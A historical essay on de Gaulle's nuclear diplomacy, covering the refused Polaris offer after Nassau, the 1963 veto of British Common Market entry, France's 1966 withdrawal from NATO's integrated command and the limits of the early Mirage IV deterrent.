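Sixteen months before Bundy's directive, Kennedy had offered France Polaris, the submarine-launched missile he had just promised to Britain. De Gaulle turned the offer down on 14 January 1963, at the press conference where he also in effect barred Britain from the Common Market. One reason was practical, since France had no submarine to carry the missile and no warhead that would fit it. He also refused to place the French force under NATO, an objection that technical help could not remove.

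### The bargain at Nassau

Britain was counting on Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft, to keep its bombers useful. When the United States decided to cancel Skybolt, Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December 1962 and secured Polaris instead. Under their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, published by the American Presidency Project, the United States would supply the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO but could use it alone if its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Both governments also promised to work towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which they did not define.

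Kennedy was at first unsure whether to make France a similar offer. According to the State Department record of 19 December, he told Macmillan that helping the French "would not change de Gaulle at all" but would increase the pressure in West Germany, which was Washington's main worry. He also said that Chancellor Adenauer had asked him not to give France atomic weapons. Macmillan replied that de Gaulle had quoted Adenauer as saying the opposite.

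Yet Kennedy also thought that giving Polaris to Britain while refusing France any help would confirm de Gaulle's view of America. The British foreign secretary, Lord Home, suggested letting France have the missile later. McNamara thought Polaris submarines would save the French a lot of money but not much time. Drawing on British archives, Steininger reports in *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle* that Kennedy then decided to offer France the missile as well.

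### What "similar" terms meant

American officials first announced that France could have Polaris on the terms Macmillan had accepted, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*. Those terms gave Britain the one thing its plans lacked, because it already had hydrogen bombs and had been receiving American warhead designs and help with submarine reactors since 1958. France was still developing a submarine reactor on land and would not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. Its existing warheads weighed 1,543 pounds (700 kilograms), twice what Polaris could carry, Time's *France* reported.

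Officials were soon calling the terms "similar". They could not be "identical" without drastic changes in American law. France would almost certainly need help to shrink its warheads, and the 1958 amendment still prohibited that help. If France had accepted the Nassau terms as they stood, it would have bought missiles it could not use for years. De Gaulle answered "Are you really sure?" when a reporter told him that Kennedy was offering him Polaris.

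The Spectator (1963) saw the equal offer as a demotion for Britain, commenting that the old inequality between Britain and France had disappeared through "a levelling-down, not a levelling-up". This fairly described the NATO conditions, which now applied to both countries, but only Britain could use the missile.

### Kennedy's version and Ball's

On 29 December Kennedy invited the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, to lunch alone with him on his yacht at Palm Beach. Alphand (1962) reported in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* that Kennedy called the Nassau proposal an "opening" and hoped France would discuss it before making a final decision.

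Kennedy described a generous version of the offer. The submarines would have entirely French crews and would not need foreign radio systems. If France's paramount interests were under threat, the crews would follow only French orders. France could also keep building other nuclear weapons, although Kennedy doubted that it could afford both programmes. He even used Suez as an example, saying that if France or Britain acted alone and the Soviet Union threatened them with missiles, they could threaten Moscow or Kiev with Polaris. During the actual Suez crisis six years earlier, the United States had pressed its allies to stop.

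Kennedy was much vaguer about the multilateral force. He did not know who would command it or who would decide to fire its weapons. It was meant to give other Europeans, above all the Germans, the impression that they had a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Alphand doubted that this would satisfy them for long.

The evidence that Kennedy might have discussed warheads comes from the same lunch. He acknowledged that France was behind Britain and that nobody could say when it would have a thermonuclear warhead for Polaris. He also knew that France was asking for nothing. Alphand, an experienced diplomat, came away feeling that the American position on nuclear cooperation, which had always been negative, "could change", but he recorded no offer. Early in January the new American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, took up the subject with de Gaulle. Time commented that nobody, not even de Gaulle, could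 yet say for certain what form the offer might finally take.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, followed a few days later and emphasized the multilateral force. He had a far stricter arrangement in mind than anything Kennedy had described to Alphand. At Nassau, according to the State Department record, Ball had said that the Americans had in mind "mixed manning", meaning crews drawn from several countries, and no right of withdrawal. So within two weeks the French had dealt with both Kennedy, who promised them their own crews, and Ball, who wanted mixed crews.

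De Gaulle would probably have refused Kennedy's offer even without Ball's visit, though the visit may have confirmed French suspicions. Pierre Messmer, the French defence minister, told WGBH that de Gaulle "didn't hesitate for one instant to refuse". Time reported just before the press conference that de Gaulle had already given his answer in private.

The multilateral force, which NATO never built, later became a plan for 25 surface ships carrying Polaris missiles, with mixed crews from NATO countries. According to Time's *Europe*, it would have had about 200 megatons of explosive power, compared with three for the French force at the time, and the United States would have kept ultimate control over firing the missiles. One French objection was that the plan would start West Germany on the way to becoming a nuclear power.

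Messmer thought the Americans had two political aims, to satisfy the Germans and to discourage the French force. Kennedy's own words support both points. He told Alphand that he wanted to dampen German nuclear ambitions, and ten days earlier he had told Macmillan that he would consider a Polaris arrangement that moved Europe "away from national deterrents".

### The Athens speech

At a NATO meeting in Athens in May 1962, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told the allies that small, independent nuclear forces were inefficient, dangerous and not credible. He also outlined "flexible response", a strategy of answering an attack in proportion before resorting to all-out nuclear war. Independent forces threatened that strategy, because a war could be kept under control only if no ally could escalate it alone. A French strike on Soviet cities would have ended any restraint.

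Messmer had come to Athens days after the Sahara test that leaked radioactive dust over him. He told WGBH that he was the only minister to reply to McNamara in the formal session, although others objected in private. He conceded that weak nuclear forces had disadvantages but said the French one would become strong. This was a reasonable reply on credibility, but it did not address the American worry about separate decisions, since a stronger French force would do more damage if France fired it against American wishes.

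Messmer said that flexible response made sense for the United States but would turn all of West Germany into a battlefield, and that a small war in so crowded a continent would quickly become a large one. France also had too few weapons to respond in stages, even if it had wanted to. He thought other European ministers accepted the strategy because they needed American troops and had no choice. He recalled that McNamara expected France to give up its nuclear force once de Gaulle was gone, but France kept it.

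Kennedy was less hostile to the French force than McNamara was, at least when he spoke to Alphand, a French ambassador. He told Alphand that one could justify an independent French force, but not with the arguments of General Pierre Gallois, a French strategist who had just published articles doubting that America would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. Kennedy insisted that defending Western Europe was a vital American interest.

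Bohlen thought American strategists had made those doubts worse. In December 1963, after a year in Paris, he complained in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk* about a theory Washington had introduced in the spring of 1961, that there should be a "pause" before nuclear weapons were used. He believed this theory had done more than anything else to help de Gaulle argue that Europe could not rely on the United States.

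### The press conference of 14 January 1963

De Gaulle spoke to some 800 journalists at the Élysée Palace, and *Political union of Europe* (von Merkatz, 1964) prints a long extract in English. He began by saying that an enemy could destroy France at any moment unless that enemy was certain to suffer terrible destruction in return. American protection had been enough, he said, while only the Americans had nuclear weapons. But Soviet weapons could now reach America, so the Americans had to put their own defence first, as he thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown. He said nobody, even in America, could say "whether, where, when, how and to what extent" the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

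In *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963), a recording broadcast on the radio station RTL, de Gaulle described American nuclear weapons as the essential guarantee of world peace. But he argued that they did not cover every danger to France, so France needed a force of its own. It would be tiny beside the American and Soviet ones, but it could kill millions of people in a few seconds, and any aggressor would have to take that into account. France might use it alongside its allies' forces, but integrating it with theirs was "inconceivable".

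De Gaulle said there was no point in buying Polaris missiles when France had "neither the submarines to launch them nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them". By the time it had both, it would probably have its own missiles too.

His other objection was about control. He accepted that France, like Britain, could reserve the right to take its forces back in an emergency, but he asked how it would do so in practice "in the unparalleled moments of nuclear apocalypse". He argued that the multilateral force would involve such a tangle of communications and outside constraints that suddenly removing one part might paralyse the rest just when it had to act.

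The practical argument showed that France did not need Polaris urgently, but not that Polaris would be useless. France's missile submarines did not enter service until the early 1970s, and they carried French missiles. But Polaris was not obsolete by then. Britain kept it on patrol until the 1990s, and buying it would have spared France much of the cost of developing a missile. De Gaulle also stopped waiting for a thermonuclear warhead only four months after turning Polaris down, and chose a fission warhead for the submarines instead.

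The argument about control applied much better to Ball's plan than to Kennedy's. Under Ball's plan the ships would have had mixed crews, and a French captain could hardly have removed France's share of the missiles from one. Kennedy's plan would have put the missiles on submarines with French crews and French radios, so the captain would only have had to obey an order from Paris.

De Gaulle also said that the United States had never offered France the kind of help with building submarines and missiles that it gave Britain, and that France had never asked for any. The second claim is hard to reconcile with French efforts in 1958 and 1959 to obtain a complete American submarine reactor. He said France would not refuse technical or strategic cooperation if its allies wanted it.

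Messmer later explained the refusal to WGBH by pointing to Britain's force, which he said was politically independent but not technically independent. De Gaulle, he said, believed that a French deterrent without technical independence would lose much of its value. A supplier of missiles may be unable to stop a launch tomorrow, but over the years it can withhold spare parts, maintenance or the next model. This can happen without any ill will. The Americans had just dropped Skybolt, which they no longer needed, and Britain had to go to Nassau to ask for another missile.

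### Macmillan's hints

Three days before he flew to Nassau, Macmillan began a two-day visit to de Gaulle at Rambouillet, outside Paris. He wanted France to agree to British membership of the Common Market, and help with nuclear weapons was potentially the most valuable thing he could give in return. What he told de Gaulle about such help is uncertain.

A few weeks later, members of parliament asked Macmillan about reports that de Gaulle was describing proposals for Franco-British nuclear cooperation, and even British support for an independent European deterrent. In Hansard's *Prime Minister and President de Gaulle*, one member invited him to deny that any such discussion had taken place, but he did not. He said he had told de Gaulle that the British force was part of the alliance but that each state kept the right to use its own weapons in national need. Steininger finds that Macmillan described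 Britain's nuclear difficulties at Rambouillet without raising cooperation. Macmillan may have kept his hints vague enough for de Gaulle to take them as a proposal. But after Nassau, de Gaulle also had a motive to exaggerate them, because they made the British look two-faced.

Macmillan could not have offered much in any case. Under the 1958 agreement, Britain needed American permission to pass on what it had learned. The Press (1962) reported, citing sources close to the talks, that more Franco-British meetings might follow if the Americans abandoned Skybolt, because Britain might then no longer feel bound by the agreement. The offer of Polaris removed that possibility within days.

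Britain still had its own secrets, including those of the hydrogen bomb it had exploded before the agreement. In 1967, a short British message would be enough to point the French towards the right design. But after four years of exchanges, British scientists would have found it hard to separate their own knowledge from American knowledge, and Britain could have lost its missiles in a quarrel over the difference. To make de Gaulle a serious offer, Macmillan would have had to risk the partnership he was about to ask Kennedy to save.

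### Nassau and the Common Market veto

De Gaulle gave mainly economic reasons for keeping Britain out of the Common Market. In CVCE's *Press conference held by General de Gaulle* (1963), he pointed out that Britain imported cheap food from the Americas and the Commonwealth and subsidised its own farmers, while the Six fixed common prices and charged levies on food from outside. He also feared that a larger Common Market would turn into "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction". He praised the Six because none of them was bound abroad by "any particular political or military accord", whereas Britain had signed such an accord at Nassau less than four weeks earlier.

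Many people at the time therefore connected the veto with Polaris, and some historians still do. According to Steininger, the French repeatedly cited Nassau in mid-January as proof of British duplicity. Messmer told WGBH that de Gaulle saw Nassau as disagreeable confirmation that Britain preferred ties with the United States to ties with Europe. Messmer believed de Gaulle vetoed British entry because he had never thought the British were sincere about Europe while they relied so heavily on America for their defence.

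Peyrefitte, the information minister, says the Nassau agreement only confirmed de Gaulle's decision to keep Britain out of the Common Market and did not cause it. He writes that the records of a cabinet meeting on 19 December and of his own talk with de Gaulle that day prove the decision was already final. That was two days before the agreement and about a week before de Gaulle had time to study it. De Gaulle told him he would close the subject for a long time, because Britain was not ready to accept the rules and would turn the Common Market into part of the Commonwealth.

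The British records that Steininger uses also suggest that the veto had been coming for some time. On 1 October 1962 Edward Heath, Britain's chief negotiator, told the cabinet that de Gaulle "had no intention of being helpful". In November de Gaulle's supporters won a parliamentary election, which left him freer to act. On 22 December the British ambassador in Paris warned that a veto was possible because of what de Gaulle had said at Rambouillet.

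Macmillan is a less reliable witness. At Nassau he assured Kennedy that a new agreement would have "absolutely none" of the feared effect on the Common Market talks, but he was trying to get Polaris at the time. On 26 December he wrote to Heath that he hoped nothing he had done "at Rambouillet or Nassau" had made Heath's task harder. He later told the Commons, rather confusingly, that Nassau was "one of many conflicting reasons" for the breakdown but not the cause.

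French ministers behaved as though the question of British entry was still open. On 11 January the foreign minister, Couve de Murville, told Heath emphatically that nothing would prevent British entry if the two sides solved the economic problems. Heath felt deceived when he heard de Gaulle three days later. Louis Joxe, another minister, told the British that when colleagues said at the 9 January cabinet meeting that the talks were close to success, de Gaulle did not contradict them. But Couve de Murville later said that he and de Gaulle had discussed how best to end the negotiations. De Gaulle's silence at the cabinet meeting is therefore weak evidence that he was still undecided.

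Peyrefitte's dates show that the text of the Nassau agreement did not cause the veto, but the British nuclear force may still have contributed to it. By 19 December Macmillan had already explained his difficulties at Rambouillet, so de Gaulle knew the British were about to look to Washington for a solution. Britain's special nuclear arrangement with the United States had also existed since 1958. Most likely de Gaulle would have kept Britain out of the Common Market even if Skybolt had worked, and Nassau gave him a better argument for doing it when he did. The negotiations in Brussels ended on 29 January.

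### Could a better offer have worked?

Kennedy improved the offer in the summer of 1963, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that on 1 August he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, which could make it eligible for information that only Britain had received. Time's *Cold War* added that he might supply technology that would spare France further tests. In return, France would have to accept some form of multilateral deterrent.

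Congress might still have refused, since its Joint Committee had set a much higher standard for "substantial progress". But the new offer addressed de Gaulle's main practical objection, the missing warhead, and he still did not accept it. Kennedy said at the same press conference that he thought France had rejected Polaris because, unlike the British, the French had not been willing to place their forces under NATO.

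Bohlen concluded that December that de Gaulle was "not interested in any conceivable offer" on atomic matters. Bohlen thought de Gaulle might pick up useful items that saved France money, but would not change any important policy in return. He left open what might have happened if the United States had agreed early on to give France atomic secrets. De Gaulle had hinted at the same possibility in his May 1959 letter to Eisenhower.

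Even without the NATO condition, de Gaulle would probably not have based the French force on a complete American missile, because it would have failed Messmer's test of technical independence. Warhead designs, guidance technology or enriched uranium would have suited him better, since France could have used them in its own weapons. He had already bought American tanker aircraft for his bombers. But in return for help, Kennedy wanted a step away from national deterrents that he could show to the Germans. Helping France perfect its own deterrent without conditions would have defeated that purpose, so by 1963 Kennedy had the least reason to give the kind of help that de Gaulle would have accepted.

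## Why did France leave NATO's integrated command in 1966?

De Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command because he objected to integration itself, and he would probably have done so even if the United States had shared its nuclear secrets with him. Nuclear exclusion mattered less directly, by leaving the United States with little to take away from him. In 1966 France withdrew its last forces from the command, recalled its officers from the allied staffs, and gave the allies about a year to move their headquarters and bases off French soil. But it remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, kept its seat on NATO's council, and repeated its promise to fight beside any ally that came under unprovoked attack.

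### The withdrawal

De Gaulle withdrew his forces from NATO command in stages. He took out the Mediterranean fleet in 1959 and the Atlantic and Channel fleets in 1963, and by the end of 1965 the French navy had only five submarines assigned to NATO. Todd (2021), in *From the NS archive*, a reprint of a *New Statesman* article of March 1966, argued that de Gaulle was only formalizing a withdrawal that was already nearly complete. That was true at sea but not on land, since The Press' *French Forces* (1966) reported that the forces he withdrew in July 1966 numbered 62,000 soldiers and airmen in West Germany, with three tactical air wings.

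De Gaulle had also publicly announced on 9 September 1965, according to *NATO's Disarray and Europe's Future*, that "the subordination known as 'integration'" would end for France by 1969 at the latest. The treaty allowed any member to leave from that year. The Americans therefore knew what he intended but not when he would act, so their accounts differ. The U.S. State Department's *Introduction* to its records calls his move "long awaited", while a diplomat in ADST (2014), a collection of oral histories, remembered "a complete surprise to us all".

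In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* of 7 March 1966, de Gaulle wrote that France would end its part in NATO's "integrated" commands and no longer place forces at NATO's disposal. France intended to recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he said was impaired by allied forces there and their constant use of French airspace. It would stay in the alliance after 1969 unless East–West relations changed fundamentally, and he offered to discuss how French and allied troops might fight together in a war, especially in Germany.

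His government gave the details in two memoranda, which the Western European Union's *Secretary-General's note on NATO–WEU relations* (1967) reprints. French forces in Germany would leave NATO command on 1 July 1966. The allied headquarters and the American and Canadian bases would leave France by 1 April 1967, though France would allow more time for a large American depot and was willing to keep a fuel pipeline open.

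The French government said it would gladly have negotiated, but that talks were bound to fail because all its partners wanted to keep the existing system or strengthen it. On 18 March the other fourteen members did declare that the integrated organisation was essential. The U.S. Government (1966) pointed out that they did so only after France had given notice, and that the United States had invited French proposals for reform for several years. Both sides had a point, since de Gaulle had never sent the detailed plan he promised Eisenhower, but the allies were very unlikely to have agreed to abolish integration if he had.

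Washington also objected on legal grounds, because four of its five base agreements with France ran for as long as the treaty did unless both governments agreed to end them sooner. It proposed a procedure that could have taken two years. In June George Ball, the acting secretary of state, got the French ambassador, Charles Lucet, to describe the April deadline as a proposal instead of a decision, according to the U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk*. This spared the Americans some embarrassment, and they then met the deadline.

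American forces had to move about 70,000 people and more than 800,000 tons of supplies, and clear around 190 installations, according to *Army And Air Force Controls Over Inventories In Europe*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Press' *U.S. Taking Planes Out Of France* (1966) gave McNamara's figures as 30,000 military personnel, 37,000 family members and 2,000 civilian employees. The air force gave up five operational bases and four standby ones, according to U.S. European Command's *March*. The main headquarters moved in the first three months of 1967.

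| Headquarters | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPE, NATO's supreme command in Europe | Near Paris | Casteau, Belgium |
| US European Command | Camp des Loges, near Paris | Stuttgart, West Germany |
| NATO Defence College | Paris | Rome |

NATO's council moved to Brussels later that year, although the French memoranda had demanded only that the military headquarters leave. McNamara praised the "remarkable efficiency" of the American move. The auditors agreed that the forces had left on time, but found that the army had lost track of $102.6 million worth of supplies.

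### De Gaulle's objections to integration

Messmer, who was still defence minister in 1966, later told WGBH that de Gaulle thought an integrated command possible in wartime but unacceptable in peacetime. De Gaulle held that a country was independent only if it commanded its own forces, and he could not accept that others might drag France into a war against his will. He also believed that generals commanded well only when they felt responsible for defending their own nation, and that integration took this feeling away. By Messmer's account, the American general Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe until 1963, admitted that he had no answer to this.

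De Gaulle had argued publicly against integration long before 1966. In a speech in November 1959, before France had tested a bomb, he called for a French strike force and said that a country that left its defence to others for long could not "maintain the idea of the State", as Goodman quotes him. He said integration had suited a time when France was weak and the danger seemed imminent, but that time was over.

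Johnson answered the argument about sovereignty on 22 March, in a letter printed in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*. He wrote that the allied forces were in France at French invitation, and that he had always seen their presence as a wise use of French sovereignty. He thought the allies could deter an attack only if they agreed their commands and plans in peacetime and practised them. Loosely coordinated national forces, he wrote, had "proved disastrous in the past". This was a serious military objection, since France's allies had learned in 1940 how hard it was to improvise a joint defence.

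France's fear of being drawn into other countries' wars had grown since the 1958 landings in Lebanon. By 1966 the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and at a press conference that February de Gaulle warned that such a conflict could escalate and engulf Europe. In its memorandum of 11 March, his government observed that the centre of international crises had moved to Asia, where the alliance as a whole was not involved. NATO's treaty did not oblige France to fight there, but if a war in Asia spread, the Soviet Union might attack American bases in France even if France had chosen to stay out. This was a stronger argument for closing the bases than for leaving the command.

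Flexible response was an older grievance that made integration more objectionable, because French divisions in Germany might have to fight a long conventional battle under an American commander while the United States held back its nuclear weapons. Messmer thought any planned retreat would soon bring the allies to the Atlantic coast. But if France's chief aim had been to stop flexible response, it would have done better to stay in NATO's military planning, where it could keep the alliance from adopting the strategy officially. NATO adopted it in December 1967, after France had left.

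De Gaulle also believed that the danger from Moscow had faded. Norstad recalled, and Messmer confirmed, that around 1960 de Gaulle got Norstad to agree that there was no immediate Soviet threat to Western Europe, and concluded that he must think first of restoring France and its morale. According to the State Department's record, de Gaulle told Ambassador Bohlen in June 1966, shortly before a state visit to the Soviet Union, that the Soviet leaders were not bellicose and wanted a détente, a relaxation of tension, which he thought the West should support. He added that this could change, and that France was staying in the alliance for that reason. Détente thus helps to explain why he thought France could safely leave the integrated command.

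The end of the Algerian war in 1962 made it easier for France to leave, because de Gaulle needed less allied support at the United Nations and much of his army was no longer tied up in Africa. But the war had been over for almost four years by March 1966, so its end cannot explain why he acted then. His re-election in December 1965, which gave him another seven-year term, fits the date better.

### The nuclear grievance and the bombers

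De Gaulle's government made two points about nuclear weapons in its March memorandum. It argued that France was equipping itself with atomic weapons whose "very nature" ruled out integration, and that a Soviet–American nuclear balance had replaced the American monopoly and changed the conditions of Western defence. Both points concerned who decides to use nuclear weapons, as did de Gaulle's demands of 1958. He did not complain in his letter that the United States had kept nuclear secrets from France.

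According to Prospect's *The way we were*, Norstad refused in 1958 to tell de Gaulle where American nuclear weapons were. A head of state would understandably resent that answer from a general whose headquarters was outside his own capital, and sharing warhead designs would not have removed the resentment.

According to Goodman, Kennedy asked Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general from 1961 to 1964, what would have happened if the United States had helped with the *force de frappe*. Stikker replied that de Gaulle "would not have been more helpful in NATO". Stikker was hardly neutral, since de Gaulle had made him wait three months for the only interview he ever got. But de Gaulle's refusal of Kennedy's conditional offers in 1962 and 1963 supports Stikker's view.

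However, France's exclusion from American nuclear help made leaving less risky. Britain relied on the United States for its Polaris missiles, so a British government that expelled American forces would have put its own deterrent at risk. Johnson had no comparable leverage over de Gaulle, because the United States had for years refused France almost all the help it could have threatened to cut off.

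De Gaulle did not wait for a strong nuclear force before leaving the command. He had begun to withdraw the fleets when France had no nuclear weapon at all. Messmer said that de Gaulle expected the nuclear force to take at least ten years to build and was counting on ten years of peace in which to do it. When de Gaulle wrote to Johnson, the first Mirage IV squadron had been in service for seventeen months, and he cited the "evolution" of France's own forces as one reason why the old arrangements no longer made sense. But if he had thought he needed a strong force before leaving, he would have waited for the missile submarines. The first of them still lacked its missiles when he launched it at Cherbourg, just as SHAPE was moving to Belgium. He called the launch "a capital day for our defense and for our independence", according to Time's *France Adieu*.

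American troops in West Germany and a less aggressive Soviet Union did more than France's nuclear bombers to make the withdrawal safe. But the bombers made it easier for de Gaulle to justify, because he could tell the French that they were taking over their own protection, and France would still have nuclear weapons of some kind when it lost the American ones.

### Warheads, planning and the troops in Germany

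That loss came at once. Under an agreement of September 1960, the United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, in American custody, for French units to use in a war. In April, the U.S. Government told Paris that the agreement would lapse on 1 July because its terms covered only forces assigned to NATO. The Press' *Nuclear Weapons* (1966) reported this in May.

France tried to keep its access to American tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for use on the battlefield. On 6 June Lucet told Ball that France would discuss letting American forces use French ports, transport and air bases in wartime. In return, it wanted the weapons to be available to French forces in wartime, as before. Ball said that the two sides would first have to settle the terms on which French troops stayed in Germany. Lucet replied that his instructions were not limited to Germany. Ball reminded him that France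 had never allowed American warheads on its soil, and Lucet, who seemed confused, said he would ask Paris for clarification. France was asking for access to American weapons three months after declaring that its own atomic weapons could not be integrated. According to Martins, the French army did not begin to receive its own tactical nuclear missile, the Pluton, until 1974.

France also lost a place in NATO's nuclear planning, though it had shown little interest in having one. In 1965, with plans for the multilateral force stalled, McNamara proposed that a select committee of defence ministers discuss how the allies might help plan the use of nuclear weapons. Every member except France approved. In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent by creating the Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers still discuss nuclear policy and plans.

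The new group fell well short of what de Gaulle had asked for in 1958. It gave its members information and some influence, but left the decision to fire American weapons with the American president. It also included West Germany, which had renounced making nuclear weapons. In March 1968 Johnson approved further arrangements for consulting the Germans, according to the U.S. State Department. West Germany now had a more regular voice in American nuclear planning than France.

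The future of the French troops in Germany was harder to settle. De Gaulle told Bohlen in June that France had no state interest in keeping them there and that they would be in about the same military position across the border, but that they could stay if the Germans wanted them. Bohlen suspected that de Gaulle expected the Germans to hear of this and hoped it would improve his bargaining position. By late July the talks were deadlocked. Cleveland (1966), in *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, wrote that his colleagues at NATO all blamed the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, who was so eager to please de Gaulle that he had probably convinced him Germany would never ask the French to go. France therefore had no need to discuss what its troops would do in a war.

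On 21 December 1966 the French and West German foreign ministers exchanged letters allowing 60,000 French soldiers to remain in West Germany, according to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*. In August 1967 General Charles Ailleret, chief of the French defence staff, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's commander in Europe, agreed on how their forces would fight together. Martins dates the agreement to 22 August, while *Ailleret-Lemnitzer Agreement*, an encyclopedia article, dates it to 10 August.

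The two generals agreed on liaison, joint exercises and a command structure that could put French forces under NATO command in a crisis, but only if France expressly consented. French land forces would fight mainly in central Europe. Martins adds that the agreement allowed NATO's commander to give French forces in Germany American nuclear support in a nuclear war. De Gaulle had therefore obtained roughly what he told Johnson he wanted, which was to cooperate in war without being subordinate in peacetime. But NATO's planners could no longer count on the French divisions until France had agreed to commit them.

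### Johnson's restraint and the charge of free-riding

In his first reply, on the evening of 7 March, Johnson wrote that de Gaulle's action raised "grave questions" about the relationship between the responsibilities and benefits of the alliance. He was in effect asking whether France meant to keep the protection without sharing the burden. After that he mostly avoided a public quarrel. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Rusk and Secretary of Defense McNamara, he wrote that he saw no benefit in debating the French position and that their task was "to rebuild NATO outside of France". According to the Sun Journal, he told McNamara that when a man asks you to leave his house, you don't argue. He was angrier than this suggests. According to *Prospect*, Rusk recalled that Johnson made him ask de Gaulle whether the Americans should move their war cemeteries out of France too. De Gaulle was visibly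 embarrassed and did not answer.

Restraint was also good policy. The United States could not punish France by withdrawing its protection, because it could hardly defend West Germany without also protecting France. A public fight might have helped de Gaulle at home and forced the Germans to choose between Paris and Washington. Johnson instead ended his letter of 22 March by telling de Gaulle that France's place would be waiting for it.

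Messmer conceded the main premise of the free-riding charge, telling WGBH that American forces in Germany significantly strengthened French security and that de Gaulle had thought the same. But he denied that the bases in France had added much. They held supplies and aircraft, not ground combat units, so in his view they made the American presence visible without making it look effective. Closing them also left French peace movements with no foreign bases to march on, which he thought explained why France, unlike Britain and West Germany, had no strong pacifist movement in the 1980s. He concluded that the whole alliance had gained.

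This reply addresses the political value of the bases but does not settle who bore the burden. The depots and pipeline in France supplied the American troops in Germany who protected the French, and the allies had to pay to move or replace most of these facilities. France was not neglecting its defence, since it still kept 60,000 men in Germany, had promised to fight and was paying for its own nuclear force. But the charge of free-riding was largely right on bases and command, because France kept the benefit of the forward defence in Germany and left the other allies with the inconvenience.

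Messmer also told WGBH that no French government had ever considered going back, and took this as proof that France had deep national reasons for leaving. President Nicolas Sarkozy took France back into the integrated command in 2009, when the Soviet Union had been gone for almost eighteen years and French troops had already served under NATO command in the Balkans and Afghanistan. But France kept its nuclear force outside NATO, as The National Interest's *Terrifying* notes, and has stayed out of the Nuclear Planning Group. Although French leaders eventually dropped de Gaulle's objection to peacetime integration, they kept his rule that no ally should help decide how France uses its nuclear weapons.

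## How independent was the French force?

Since the first Mirage IV bomber went on alert in 1964, only the French president has been able to order a French nuclear strike. De Gaulle also wanted a force that France had made itself and that could deter an attack from any direction. For its first ten years the force fell well short of this. The bombers relied on American tankers and probably could not have reached Moscow, France had no system to warn of a missile attack, and from 1970 American officials were secretly helping to fix its missiles.

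### The Mirage IV

In *Unfit for purpose* (2021), Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe argue that the French force was neither independent nor a credible deterrent before 1974. They compared French, British, American and Soviet records with their own calculations of what the weapons could do. Pelopidas is a political scientist, and Philippe is a former nuclear weapon safety engineer.

Some of the best evidence for doubting the force's independence comes from inside the French programme. On 27 July 1959, more than six months before the first test, Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, sent de Gaulle a top secret note warning that a small number of atomic weapons risked producing "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". France could not use them in a minor war, he wrote, citing Britain at Suez. Using them first in a major war would be national suicide, because a few tens of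 hydrogen bombs could wipe France out. Perrin was not a neutral adviser, having objected to military plutonium as early as 1951, but the imbalance he described was real.

The air force had planned its bombers for a joint attack. In a staff note of April 1959, planners assumed that the United States, Britain and France would together destroy 20 Soviet cities about 2,500 kilometres away. France would attack two of them, which would require about 40 strategic bombers. To get through the Soviet defences alone, France would need at least 316, which the planners dismissed as not credible. France eventually built 40 bombs and put 36 aircraft into its front-line squadrons, with nine aircraft ready to take off at any time. The independent force was therefore about the size that planners had thought France needed for its small part in a joint attack.

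The aircraft were also less capable than the planners had assumed. In spring 1959 Dassault, the manufacturer, was developing a large version, the Mirage IVB, which needed either four engines or two bigger American ones. Pierre Guillaumat, by then minister of the armed forces, cancelled it that August and chose a smaller model, the IVA. The IVA could reach its Soviet targets only by refuelling in the air, and could not get home afterwards. In January 1961 General Grimal, the air force's second-in-command, told his attachés in London and Washington to look for "second choice" tankers. He accepted their faults because France would need them only when it had no choice but to use "the weapon of despair". In July 1962 Messmer asked McNamara for tankers, and the United States agreed to sell France 12 Boeing KC-135s.

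Refuelling added only about 300 miles to the bomber's range. Pelopidas and Philippe work through a flight from Cambrai, in northern France, to Moscow. To avoid the air defences of Eastern Europe it would have gone north, over the tip of Denmark and then Finland, a distance of about 1,650 miles. After refuelling, the bomber still had 1,350 miles to fly on a full load of about 15,000 litres. If it flew half the distance faster than sound, it would burn about 17.5 litres a mile, enough for some 860 miles, and would run dry almost 500 miles short of Moscow. Their estimates of fuel use at other speeds give these results:

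| Flight after refuelling, at high altitude | Litres per mile | Miles on a full load | Miles short of Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supersonic | 24 | 625 | 725 |
| Half supersonic | 17.5 | 860 | 490 |
| All subsonic | 12 | 1,250 | 100 |

Burning about 7 per cent less fuel would remove the shortfall in the last case. An air staff map of May 1961, which Pelopidas and Philippe cite, showed Moscow within reach of a one-way mission by the northern route. But a bomber flying slowly at high altitude was an easy target for Soviet missiles. A year after the Mirage IV entered service, the air force switched to low-level attacks, which halved its range. Moscow was therefore out of reach on any flight likely to succeed. Other cities on the 1959 list, such as Riga, Minsk and Kaliningrad, were much closer.

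The bombs were also too small for what de Gaulle said he wanted. At various times he told his ministers that France had to be able to kill a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were Frenchmen, which meant at least 30 million people. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a city such as Moscow or Kiev. Even if all 36 bombers had got through and each had killed 130,000 people, the total would have been under five million. That is far below de Gaulle's figures, but the prospect of such losses might still have deterred a Soviet leader from attacking France.

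The Mirage IV carried a British navigation radar, American radio equipment and a jamming system that Dassault developed with an American grant. None of this equipment let Washington or London stop a French attack. But the tankers Messmer requested did not meet his own standard of technical independence, since France would depend on American spare parts to keep them flying.

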